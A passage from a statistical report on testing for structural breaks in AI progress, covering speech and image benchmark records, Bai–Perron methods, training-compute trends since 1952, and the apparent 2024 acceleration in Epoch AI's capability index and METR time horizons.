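The Chow test assumes independent errors that are as likely to fall above the trend as below it. A result enters a series of records only if it beats every earlier one, so the series can include lucky results but excludes most unlucky ones.

Suppose a field makes no progress, and each new result differs from the others only by independent luck. The nth result sets a new record with probability 1/n, so a hundred results produce 5.2 records on average, 2.9 of them in the first ten. The record keeps improving, quickly at first and then slowly, even though the methods do not. Records also come faster if the number of attempts per year rises sharply.

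Switchboard probably attracted more attempts after 2011. According to Saon and colleagues, it became the standard test for large-vocabulary speech recognition after Seide's group showed how much deep networks could improve results on it. Some of the later acceleration may therefore come from more teams trying, though lucky results from more attempts could hardly account on their own for a two-thirds drop in the error rate in six years.

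A lucky record also delays the next one. If the trend in error falls by 20% a year and a team reports a result 20% below the trend, a result on the trend cannot set a record for about a year. The dates of the records therefore depend on how far results fall from the trend, but the test treats the dates as fixed.

A plateau adds no points to a series of records, even though nine years of stagnation should be strong evidence of a slow trend. The gap on Switchboard from 2002 to 2011 is also ambiguous, because teams may have tried and failed to beat 16.4%, or they may have stopped reporting results on the 2000 calls after NIST moved on to newer tests.

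The systems that set successive records also share much of their design. IBM or Microsoft set all seven records from May 2014 onwards, and each company kept improving its own earlier system. The eight results from August 2013 onwards typically lie within 3% of the line fitted to them, and this small scatter inflates the F statistic.

One alternative is to assume that each record starts from the last one, so that errors accumulate. The evidence for a slope change then comes from the gains between records, weighted by the time each gain took. For the twelve results on the 2000 test, the average gain is 0.02 halvings a year before August 2011 and 0.28 after it. The difference is 4.5 standard errors, which is still clearly significant. For the mixed series from 1993, split in August 2013, the rates are 0.13 and 0.33. That difference is only 1.8 standard errors, so the evidence from this longer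 record is weaker under the accumulated-error model.

### Scores near the floor

A series can also bend because few avoidable errors remain. Suppose 4 points of a 20% error rate come from unclear speech or disputed transcripts, and research halves the avoidable errors that make up the rest every three years. The total falls from 20% to 12%, 8%, 6% and 5%. These are reductions of 40%, 33%, 25% and 17%, so progress seems to slow on a log scale even though research removes avoidable errors at a constant rate.

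Nobody knows exactly how low the error rate on Switchboard can go. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, put human error on such calls below 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the widely cited 4% figure to a personal communication. They sent the test calls to professional transcribers as part of the transcribers' normal work and measured 5.9%. Saon and colleagues obtained 5.1% from the best of three transcribers, after a fourth had checked the work.

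These figures measure disagreement with the reference transcript, which people also made. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of other calls, where extremely careful transcripts differed from one another by 4.1% to 4.5%.

The 2000 test may exaggerate how well the models handle new speakers, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the usual training data. Saon and colleagues note that their models are very good at memorising speech patterns from training.

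By June 2022, the best published result was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). Adding this one result near the floor, dated June 2022, to the other twelve lowers the F statistic for a break before August 2013 from 220 to 11.6. It also lowers the estimated rate of progress after the break from 20% to 11% a year. The test still rejects a single line for the whole series.

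### Effective sample size

Dependent errors make a series less informative than its number of points suggests. If each error has a correlation of r with the one before it, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the mean of n results is about as precise as the mean of this many independent ones:

n·(1 − r)/(1 + r)

For n = 15 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 15 × 0.5/1.5 = 5. It is an approximation for long series, and the exact figure for 15 results is 5.5.

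It is only a guide for a trend, because a slope or a jump depends on differences between results, and a shared error partly cancels in a difference. For 15 evenly spaced results with r = 0.5, direct calculation gives these effective sizes:

| Quantity estimated | Effective number of results |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 |
| Slope of a single line | 6.7 |
| Kink in the middle | 7.8 |
| Level shift in the middle, with a common slope | 11.5 |

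Dependence therefore hurts estimates of a kink more than estimates of a jump. The calculation also takes r and sigma as known, but in a short series, estimates of both from the residuals are usually too low, which produces extra false alarms. Records are unevenly spaced in time, and a single r cannot describe both a gap of one month and a gap of nine years.

### Carrying a record forward

Researchers sometimes turn a record series into yearly or daily data by repeating the current record until someone beats it. On Switchboard, the 16.4% record would fill every year from 2002 to 2010. This makes the plateau visible and gives the series regular dates, but the extra rows contain no new measurements.

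The ImageNet scores show how badly duplicate entries can distort the test's result. On log error, the eight scores gave an F of 1.24, with 4 degrees of freedom for the scatter and a p-value of 0.38. If a researcher enters each score three times, all the sums of squares triple and the degrees of freedom rise to 20. F then rises fivefold to 6.2, and the p-value falls to 0.008.

The effective sample size formula gives the right answer for data at a shorter interval if r is the correlation between consecutive values at that interval. Fifteen yearly values with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective sample size of 5. A yearly correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a daily correlation of 0.998, so the 5,475 daily values from the same fifteen years have an effective sample size of 5.2.

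### Pooling several benchmarks

Testing several records together could detect a break that a single record may be too short to show. *Testing For and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series* (Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock, 1998) develops methods for series that break on the same date. The confidence interval for that date narrows as more series share the break.

A test at a known date detects a level shift of 2 sigma in the middle of 12 results 34% of the time. If four benchmarks have that same shift and independent errors, testing them together raises the noncentrality from 3 to 12 and the power to 92%. Letting the size of the shift differ between benchmarks adds three parameters and lowers the power to about 75%.

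Correlated errors remove much of this gain. If the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of c, K benchmarks contribute as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)·c) independent ones. With c = 0.5, four benchmarks contribute as much as 1.6 independent ones, and the power is 57%. At that correlation, no number of benchmarks can contribute more than two independent ones would, so the power cannot exceed about 69%.

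After 2012, image recognition, object detection and speech recognition systems shared network designs and hardware. Girshick and colleagues trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs before adapting it to PASCAL VOC. When they replaced it with a deeper network from the 2014 ImageNet contest, the score of their detector, R-CNN, on VOC 2007 rose from 58.5% to 66.0%. Xiong and colleagues used the same deeper design, and a version of ResNet, to recognise speech. Seide's group, Girshick's and IBM's all trained their networks on Nvidia graphics processors. A better network or a faster chip could therefore push all three records below their trends in the same year, and a pooled test that assumed the records were independent would count one advance three times.

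The three benchmarks also do not share a common date, as the test requires. Deep networks took the record on Switchboard in 2011 and on ImageNet in 2012, and R-CNN took it on PASCAL VOC in late 2013. A test that assumes a 2012 break in all three therefore uses the wrong year for Switchboard and PASCAL VOC. Researchers can avoid this by aligning each series on its own first neural-network entry.

Alignment cannot correct for the choice of benchmarks. People remember these three because deep learning succeeded on them. Suppose a researcher examines twenty independent benchmarks, none of which has a break, and keeps the three with the largest apparent speed-ups. On average, those three lie 1.9, 1.4 and 1.1 standard errors above zero. Pooling them gives a statistic of about 2.5 standard errors, which would look significant in an ordinary test. To avoid this, the researcher has to fix the list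 of benchmarks before looking at their results, for example by taking every one with at least five results before 2012, without dropping those on which deep learning failed.

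## Several breaks in training compute, 1952 to 2024

Deep networks spread through speech and image recognition while researchers were also using faster chips and larger training runs, so the resources behind AI may have a break of their own. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of these resources to measure. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates for 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022 and describes three eras: slow growth until 2010, much faster growth after that, and from late 2015 a separate group of models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest.

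Three eras imply two breaks, and a test for a single break can miss both, particularly when the series returns to its first trend after the second break. The usual tool for several breaks is the Bai–Perron method, which estimates all the break dates together.

### How the method finds the dates

For a given number of breaks m, the method fits a separate line to each of the m + 1 segments and picks the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals. Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical. A series of 100 points with five breaks and at least five points per segment has 17,259,390 possible divisions. But these divisions reuse the same segments, and 100 points contain at most 100 × 101/2 = 5,050 segments.

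Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, exploit this with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the large one from the stored answers:

1. Fit a line to every admissible segment and store its sum of squared residuals.
2. For every point t, find the best single break in the data up to t by adding pairs of stored sums.
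3. For two breaks, try every position for the last segment and add its sum to the best one-break result for the points before it. Repeat for each further break.

In symbols, with best(m, t) as the smallest total for the first t points and m breaks:

best(m, t) = minimum over s of [best(m − 1, s) + SSR(s + 1, t)]

This method finds the best overall division because, whatever the last segment is, the points before it should also be divided in the best way. Adding a third or fourth break takes little extra computing time, since the sums for every segment are already stored.

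The invented benchmark record with a 3-point jump in July 2012 has only 12 results, few enough to check by hand. If each segment must contain at least three results, there are ten ways to divide the record into three segments.

| Breaks | New lines start | Total of squared residuals | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.13 | −5.2 |
| 1 | Jul 2012 | 1.68 | −11.2 |
| 2 | Jan 2011 and Jan 2013 | 1.15 | −8.3 |

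Allowing too many breaks can make the method miss a date it would otherwise find. When allowed one break, it correctly chooses July 2012, but when allowed two it places neither there, because the three results from January 2011 to July 2012 happen to lie almost exactly on a steep line. Keeping the July 2012 break and adding another would give a total of 1.41 at best.

### How many breaks to accept

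Since extra breaks never worsen the fit, their number needs a separate rule. The last column of the table uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter. The lowest value wins. Han and Taamouti (2016), in *Partial Structural Break Identification*, give the standard version for breaks, which for straight lines is:

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + (2(m + 1) + m)·ln(n)

Each line has two coefficients, and each break date counts as one more parameter. For the invented record, BIC is lowest with one break, which is the correct number. Some software doesn't count the dates as parameters. The BIC values for one and two breaks would then be nearly equal, at −13.7 and −13.2.

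The alternative is to use tests, of which there are three kinds:

- The sup-F test for a fixed number of breaks compares a single line with the best fit that has, say, two breaks.
- The double-maximum test takes the largest of these statistics over every number of breaks up to a limit, usually five, so the researcher need not choose a number in advance.
- The sequential test keeps the breaks already found and looks for one more inside each segment.

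On the invented record, the sequential test starts from the break in July 2012. The best additional split lowers the total from 1.677 to 1.414, so F = (0.263/2)/(1.414/6) = 0.56, and the search ends at one break.

Casini and Perron recommend running the double-maximum test first to check whether there is any break. The sequential test can stop too early if it starts from zero breaks, because two breaks in opposite directions may offset each other so that a test for a single break misses them.

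Estima's *BAIPERRON Procedure*, a software manual, includes an example with this problem. The example models each year's UK inflation from the previous year's, using 40 annual observations from 1948 to 1987. The best two-break fit splits the series after 1967 and after 1975. The coefficient on the previous year's inflation rises from 0.27 to 1.34 and then falls to 0.68.

The F statistic for a single break is 2.67, too small to be significant even at a date fixed in advance, so a sequential search starting from zero breaks would stop without finding any. Adding a second break gives an F of 7.71. The information criteria also give conflicting results. The table includes LWZ, which has a heavier penalty than BIC, and all values in the table are per observation.

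| Breaks | BIC in the manual | BIC counting the dates | LWZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.99 | −6.99 | −6.89 |
| 1 | −6.94 | −6.85 | −6.74 |
| 2 | −7.13 | −6.95 | −6.83 |

The manual's BIC gives two breaks, and LWZ gives none. With 40 observations, counting the two break dates as parameters, as Han and Taamouti's formula does, is enough to change BIC's result to none.

### What two breaks demand of 20 points

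The minimum segment length matters even more in a short series. Estima's default is the number of coefficients, which is two for a straight line. Five breaks could then split the 12 invented results into six pairs, and a line would fit each pair exactly. With all residuals at zero, BIC would be minus infinity, so minimizing BIC would select five breaks. Estima warns that very short segments tend to pick out unusual points and can make BIC fall steadily as the number of breaks grows.

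Fitting two breaks in level and slope to 20 points requires eight estimates: three levels, three slopes and two dates. The usual 15% trimming allows segments of three points, which leave one degree of freedom each. Even if the breaks divide the record equally, each segment has six or seven points. A jump then has to be about 1.2 times as large, and a slope change about 1.8 times as large, to have the same noncentrality as one at a single break in the middle of the same record. The factor is larger for slopes because their precision depends on the cube of the segment's length.

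Simulations of the method have mostly used much longer series. Bai and Perron (2006), in *Multiple Structural Change Models*, checked whether their large-sample results hold in finite samples, using series of 120 and 240 observations according to Han and Taamouti. Casini and Perron report that in this study the double-maximum test was almost as powerful as a test that specified the correct number of breaks, and that the sequential procedure estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

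Han and Taamouti simulated data with zero, one or two breaks, including cases where only some coefficients changed. With 120 observations, the standard BIC found the correct number of breaks 51% of the time on average in their main set of cases. It did very well when every coefficient changed, reaching 98% in one case with independent errors. Information criteria often missed breaks altogether, partly because the penalty counts every coefficient as changing at a break, even when only one does.

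*Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (Antoshin, Berg and Souto, 2008) describes the method as reliable in large samples but substantially off in size and power in smaller ones. The paper therefore simulates new critical values for each dataset, as the bootstrap does for a single break. This worked substantially better for most kinds of series with as few as 50 observations, which is still two and a half times the length of the longest benchmark record considered here.

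### Lines that do not have to meet

The standard Bai–Perron method does not fit kinks, because its shortcut depends on fitting each segment separately. If the lines had to meet, changing one would move the end of the next, and the stored sums would no longer add up to the right total.

Holding the intercept constant and letting only the slope change does not produce a kink, in which the two trend lines meet at the break. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik 2022) shows why. In a series of six points with a break after the third, a kink needs a variable with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, which counts time since the break. The standard algorithm uses 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 6, which counts time since the start of the series, so the two lines meet at time zero and leave a gap at the break.

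Doornik's alternative starts with a set of dates, removes one at a time, and checks whether another date fits better. It stops when no replacement improves the fit. It can fit joined lines, but it may stop at a good set of dates rather than the best one.

Fitting joined lines can also misdate breaks. If a series has two jumps and the researcher looks for one, the estimated date approaches one of the true dates as the series grows, but if it has two kinks, the estimate may approach neither. Suppose a benchmark has evenly spaced results from 2000 to 2024, and its yearly progress speeds up by the same amount in 2008 and again in 2016. Without noise, the best single kink falls in 2012, when the rate of progress did not change. The fit would look convincing because it accounts for 93% of the curvature that a straight line misses.

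One remedy is to analyse yearly gains instead of levels. A kink in the level is a jump in the yearly gain, and the dates of jumps do not have this problem. Doornik's simulations support this for series of 100 evenly spaced observations. But yearly gains are noisy on a short record, and if the observations are unevenly spaced, the researcher has to divide each gain by the time since the previous observation.

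### The three eras of training compute

Sevilla and colleagues chose the periods themselves instead of using the Bai–Perron method. They fitted a line to the logarithm of compute in each period and calculated doubling times. To obtain 95% intervals, they resampled the systems 1,000 times and multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, because the estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of two.

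| Period | Systems | Number | Median doubling time, months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.2 (17.0 to 29.3) |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.6 (4.3 to 9.0) |
| Sep 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 10.1 (7.7 to 17.1) |
| 1952 to 2009 | Record-setting | 10 | 19.7 (14.4 to 30.4) |
| 2009 to 2016 | Record-setting | 7 | 7.0 (3.1 to 11.9) |

Around 2010, one trend in training compute replaced another, which is a break in the usual sense. In late 2015, by contrast, a second trend began alongside the existing one. A few companies started to train much larger models, beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, while the training compute of regular-scale models continued to double every five to six months. The Bai–Perron method assigns each date to a single segment with a single line, so it cannot represent two trends at the same time.

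The division into two groups is also partly a judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a numerical cutoff that reproduced their selection. They say other interpretations are possible, though moving the cutoff changed the doubling times only slightly.

### Why the speed-up shows in 17 records

A record-setting model here is one trained with more compute than any earlier model. Only 17 models up to 2016 qualify, yet the intervals for the two doubling times do not overlap.

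The main reason is that a threefold change in the rate of exponential growth soon produces a large gap. The old trend adds 0.6 doublings a year and the new one adds 1.7, so after seven years the new trend is 7.7 doublings above the old one, or about 200 times as high. If the seven later records were evenly spread, the published R-squared of 0.81 implies that a typical record lay about two doublings, or a factor of four, from its trend. Measured in doublings, the gap between the trends after seven years is nearly four times that distance.

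The length of the early period also helps. The ten records before 2010 are few and scattered, but they cover more than half a century, so the standard error of the old slope is about 0.1 doublings a year. ImageNet's two contests before AlexNet were a year apart. The standard error there was three times as large, measured in halvings of the error rate a year, and the change in slope was much smaller.

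In a rough test based on the R-squared values for both periods, the two slopes have standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.37 doublings a year, so the difference of 1.1 between them is about 2.9 standard errors. The p-value would be about 0.03 if the errors were independent and the break date had been fixed beforehand, but it was not. The square of this ratio is about 8.3, slightly below Andrews's threshold of 8.68 for one changing parameter at an unknown date. The 17 records alone would therefore leave some doubt about whether the slope changed.

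Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setting budgets, because a few extravagant projects can dominate the result. The full dataset is stronger evidence. Counting both scales, the 19 systems from before 2010 give a doubling time of 21.3 months, and the 98 from 2010 onwards give 5.6 months. But older and less-cited systems are harder to find, and the selection favours systems that later became well known.

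### 2010 or 2012

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018), with an addendum on older systems, put the break at 2012. It found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. OpenAI's explanation was that few researchers used graphics processors (GPUs) for machine learning before 2012, which made large training runs difficult.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because of the history of the field. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by 2006. By 2010 some networks had nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and had set records on handwritten digits. Leading speech recognition laboratories turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. This argument is useful because it does not depend on the compute figures, but it dates the spread of a method, and compute growth may have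 changed at a different time.

Moving the boundary from 2010 to 2012 hardly changes the doubling times for training compute, because only seven systems fall between the two dates. With a boundary at 2010, the doubling time is 21.3 months before and 5.6 months after. With a boundary at 2012, it is 19.6 months before and 5.7 months after. The doubling times therefore cannot be used to decide which boundary is right.

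The choice of boundary year does affect the size of the apparent jump. When the boundary is 2010, the old line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the new one starts at 10¹⁵, five times higher. When it is 2012, the old line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the new one starts at 10¹⁷, about 30 times higher. The lines do not have to meet, and splitting a series two years after a kink would open a gap like this without any leap, so the 2012 fit does not by itself show that compute leapt in the year of AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition.

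A proper comparison would fit joined lines at every candidate date, using the same systems each time, and report the range of dates that fit almost equally well. Neither analysis does this. A change around 2010 to 2012 is well supported, but the choice of year within that range is mostly a convention.

The much larger disagreement, between 3.4 and 5.7 months, comes from where the series ends. Sevilla and colleagues also find a short doubling time, 3.7 months, for systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017. That period includes both regular models and the first very large ones, so a single line fitted to both is steeper.

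### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI, the research group that produces the capability index used with TasteVal, updated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It found that the earlier trend had held, with training compute for notable models published between 2010 and May 2024 growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, or doubling every 5.9 months.

This time Epoch AI searched for a break. It compared a single exponential against two alternatives, a kink and a combined jump and slope change, and chose the date that gave the lowest BIC. Every segment had to contain at least ten models, so the 17 record-setting models could not be split. A series of 20 models could break only in the middle, and two breaks would need at least 30.

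For all notable models together, a single exponential had the lowest BIC, 6.2 points below the kink model. A chi-squared test gave the kink a p-value of 0.011, but chi-squared thresholds are too low when the researcher has searched for the break date. The kink had a lower BIC than the single exponential in 42% of resamples, so Epoch AI could not rule out a change.

The result was clearer for frontier models, those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Growth in their training compute slowed around 2018. The details depend on two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used exceptionally large amounts of compute, mostly to play simulated games.

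| Model of the trend | BIC, with both AlphaGo programs | Latest growth per year | BIC, without them | Latest growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 239.3 | 5.3 times | 222.4 | 5.3 times |
| Kink | 201.4 | 3.3 times | 201.5 | 4.2 times |
| Jump and slope change | 195.1 | 4.4 times | 203.2 | 4.8 times |

Either kind of break fits far better than a single exponential, with or without the two programs. Removing these two data points changes the best fit from a jump with a slope change to a kink, in which growth slows without a jump in level. The estimate of recent growth ranges from 3.3 to 4.8 times a year.

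Epoch AI preferred the kink model fitted without the AlphaGo programs, which puts the slowdown in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Its figure of 4.2 times a year for growth after 2018 comes from that model. When the model allows a jump, estimated growth after the break is 4.8 times a year, with an interval of 3.8 to 6.0. This interval includes 5.3, the rate from a single exponential. The evidence for some change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the yearly rate fell.

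Epoch AI suggested that early deep learning experiments were small enough for developers to scale up quickly by using more of the existing hardware, while later, larger runs required dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation, and a break caused by tighter budgets would look the same.

### Why a performance break does not identify its cause

OpenAI attributes progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. Performance can improve faster even if only one of these speeds up.

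Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of training compute lowers a benchmark's error rate by 0.1 halvings, or about 7%, and that better methods lower it by another 0.1 halvings a year. At the pre-2010 growth rate of compute, compute contributes about 0.06 halvings a year, and error falls by 10% a year in total. At the later growth rate, compute contributes about 0.21 halvings a year, and error falls by 20% a year. The rate of progress doubles, with a clear kink, even though methods improve at the same rate throughout. These rates are close to those on Switchboard, where error fell by at most about 8% a year before deep learning and by 20% a year afterwards.

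Training compute also rose within the ImageNet series. By OpenAI's estimates, training AlexNet took about 470 quadrillion operations in 2012, and training a ResNet took about 10,000 quadrillion in 2015. That is a 21-fold increase in just over three years, or a doubling about every nine months. Some of the fall in the winning error over those years may be due to the extra compute, so better network designs may not explain the whole slope after 2012.

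Adding compute to the regression seems a natural solution, but it works only if compute departs from its own trend. Suppose a researcher models the logarithm of the error rate as:

log error = a + b·t + g·log(compute) + d·(t − T)·D

Here g is the effect of compute and d is any further change in slope after date T, such as a faster improvement in methods. If the logarithm of compute also follows a straight line with a kink of size c at T, then g·log(compute) adds a kink of g·c. If every system lies exactly on this compute trend, the data determine only the total, g·c + d, and adding more results cannot separate the two parts.

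In practice, systems scatter around that trend, so the researcher can compare models from the same year that used different amounts of compute. This comparison requires a compute figure for each result, and some papers omit the information needed to estimate one. Short benchmark records also provide few results for estimating another coefficient.

Comparing the break dates does not solve the problem either. Casini and Perron describe tests of whether two series broke at the same time, including one for joined trends. Researchers developed that test to check whether global temperatures and the forces that warm the climate changed slope together around 1960. A common break date for AI performance and compute would be consistent with compute driving performance, but also with one new method driving both. The compute dates are also so uncertain that the test would have little power to distinguish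 2010 from 2012.

Deep learning could plausibly have driven both the growth in compute and the gains in performance. Deep networks gave researchers a reason to buy more compute because their results kept improving as the networks grew. If so, the extra compute was one of the ways deep learning improved performance, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. OpenAI makes a related point when it describes compute as often complementary to algorithmic advances.

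Comparisons that change one input at a time can provide better evidence about causes. Seide's group trained its older speech recogniser and its deep network on the same calls, so extra data cannot explain the network's lower error rate. Extra compute could still explain part of the difference, unless both systems were trained with the same amount of compute. For language models, Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the performance gains in the decade before 2024 to larger scale. That estimate covers a later period and a different kind of model, so it does not give the share for image or speech recognition around 2012.

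## The 2024 acceleration and the uncertainty of a break date

The figures for training compute do not show whether growth sped up in 2010 or in 2012. Even the best-documented recent break in AI performance has an uncertain date. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also found that growth in the time horizons published by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, sped up by 40% from October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans.

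### The kink of April 2024

The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Of the 149 models in the analysis, released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted joined lines to these records, tried 5,000 candidate dates for the join, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. It then resampled the models to get the intervals.

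| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The model with a kink has a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line, and it had the lower BIC in about 80% of resamples.

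Epoch AI did not run a sup-Wald test, but the published scores are enough to compute one. Adding a kink to the trend line lowers the sum of squared residuals from 237 to 138, so F = (237 − 138)/(138/14), or about 10.0. This is slightly above Andrews's critical values for one changing parameter, which are 8.68 with 15% trimming and 9.71 with 5%. Estimating the residual variance from the single-line fit instead, as Boldea and Hall recommend for small samples, lowers the statistic to about 7.1, below both values. The evidence for a kink in these 17 records is therefore moderate.

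The scatter is also very uneven. The record rose from 104 to 119 points between December 2021 and March 2022, then by only 8 points in the next two years. The first five records account for 78% of the squared error around the kinked trend. Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are uncertain, but reports that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions.

### A test on artificial data

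*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index and tests how soon it would reveal an acceleration. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two.

For the test, they created artificial models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and faster after it. The difficulty of the artificial benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. One example had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model taking a random quarter of them. Ho and colleagues then did the following:

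1. Estimate the capabilities from the benchmark scores alone.
2. Fit joined lines to the frontier models, with the break date unknown.
3. Report an acceleration if the ratio of the new slope to the old one exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

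The quick detection comes with many false alarms. In artificial series without an acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If someone initially gives an acceleration a 50% chance, a detection should raise that probability only to 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%, even if the procedure never misses an acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

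On the real scores, they found a break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. An estimate would fall below 2 about half the time even if the slope had exactly doubled, so this result is not evidence against a doubling. A ratio of 2.05 would not have settled the question either, because a steady trend often produces ratios above 2.

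### Gradual acceleration

A break test rejects a single straight line when the series bends enough, whether the bend is sudden or spread over several years. If each year's gain exceeds the last by the same amount, a kink in the middle of the record reproduces about 94% of the resulting curvature. A break test will therefore detect this gradual acceleration almost as easily as a real kink.

Only the remaining 6% distinguishes a kink from this kind of gradual acceleration. If 20 evenly spaced results have a kink in the middle, and the new trend ends 8 sigma from the old one, a test against a straight line detects the kink more than 99% of the time. A test of whether adding a kink at the true date improves the fit of a quadratic curve, which allows for steady acceleration, detects it only about 22% of the time.

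Epoch AI notes that its analysis did not compare the kink with a smooth curve. The slope of a quadratic curve fitted to the same 17 records rises gradually from 6 points a year in December 2021 to 16 in November 2025. The curve's squared residuals sum to 180, compared with 237 for the straight line and 138 for the kink. Its BIC is 48.6, only 1.6 higher than that of the kink, which has one more parameter. The kink fits somewhat better, but the difference is too small to rule out a gradual acceleration.

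Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted another smooth shape, a single S-curve, to 15 record time horizons from METR. Growth in the horizon speeds up along this curve until June 2025 and then slows, with no break at any date. They present the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

### Prediction as the criterion

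Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares breaks and smooth curves by how well they predict later results. Unnecessary parameters tend to make predictions worse, even though they improve the fit to past data. The analysis covers four measures of capability:

- the Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools

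Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One version contained only records, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series that filled the days between records, one by repeating the latest record and the other by linear interpolation. The daily series weight each gap between releases by its length, but like the carried-forward Switchboard record, they contain no new measurements.

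Seven of the eight candidate curves were a straight line, a line with an optional kink, and five smooth curves that speed up at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The eighth candidate used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024.

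Epoch AI fitted each curve to the results up to a cutoff, used it to predict the next six months of results, then moved the cutoff forward by one result and repeated the process. It then dropped results one at a time, or in blocks for the daily series, to see which other curves could plausibly have ranked first.

The Capabilities Index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with a jump in performance and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the analysis could not determine a growth rate, partly because the prediction period was short. Predictions for the Capabilities Index start in June 2024 and the report came out in April 2026, so they cover fewer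 than four separate six-month periods.

A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which limits the power to detect a break. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence that progress there did not speed up. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

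### April or September

The estimated date affects which explanations are plausible. A kink in April 2024 would have come five months before the first reasoning models, so they could not have started it. But the April date depends on requiring the two lines to meet.

In an update from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 10 record-setting models without reasoning and 13 with it. The index rose by 6 points a year along the first line and 14 along the second. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points higher, a lead of about nine months at 6 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. If progress both jumped and sped up in September 2024, a statistical model that forces the lines to meet will tend to date the change several months too early.

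The 17 records from the first analysis are compatible with either account. Two separate lines, split at the release of o1-mini in September 2024, have a sum of squared residuals of 133, slightly less than the 138 for the April kink. Both models have four parameters if the September date was chosen independently of the data. This is doubtful, because analysts single out September 2024 partly for how well the new models scored.

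Allowing a jump also weakens the evidence that progress became faster. The slope of the separate lines rises from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year. This difference is 1.6 standard errors if the test assumes the same scatter throughout, and 2.9 if it allows for the larger scatter of the early records.

The date of the break in METR's time horizons is just as unclear. An informal re-analysis of the record horizons refitted the kink several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of October 2024, also from METR's data, falls outside this range.

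Samples that each drop a fifth of the points understate the uncertainty because they share most of their points. For an ordinary average, the spread across such samples is about half the true standard error. For TasteVal, too, the existence of a break was more certain than its date.

### Confidence sets for a break date

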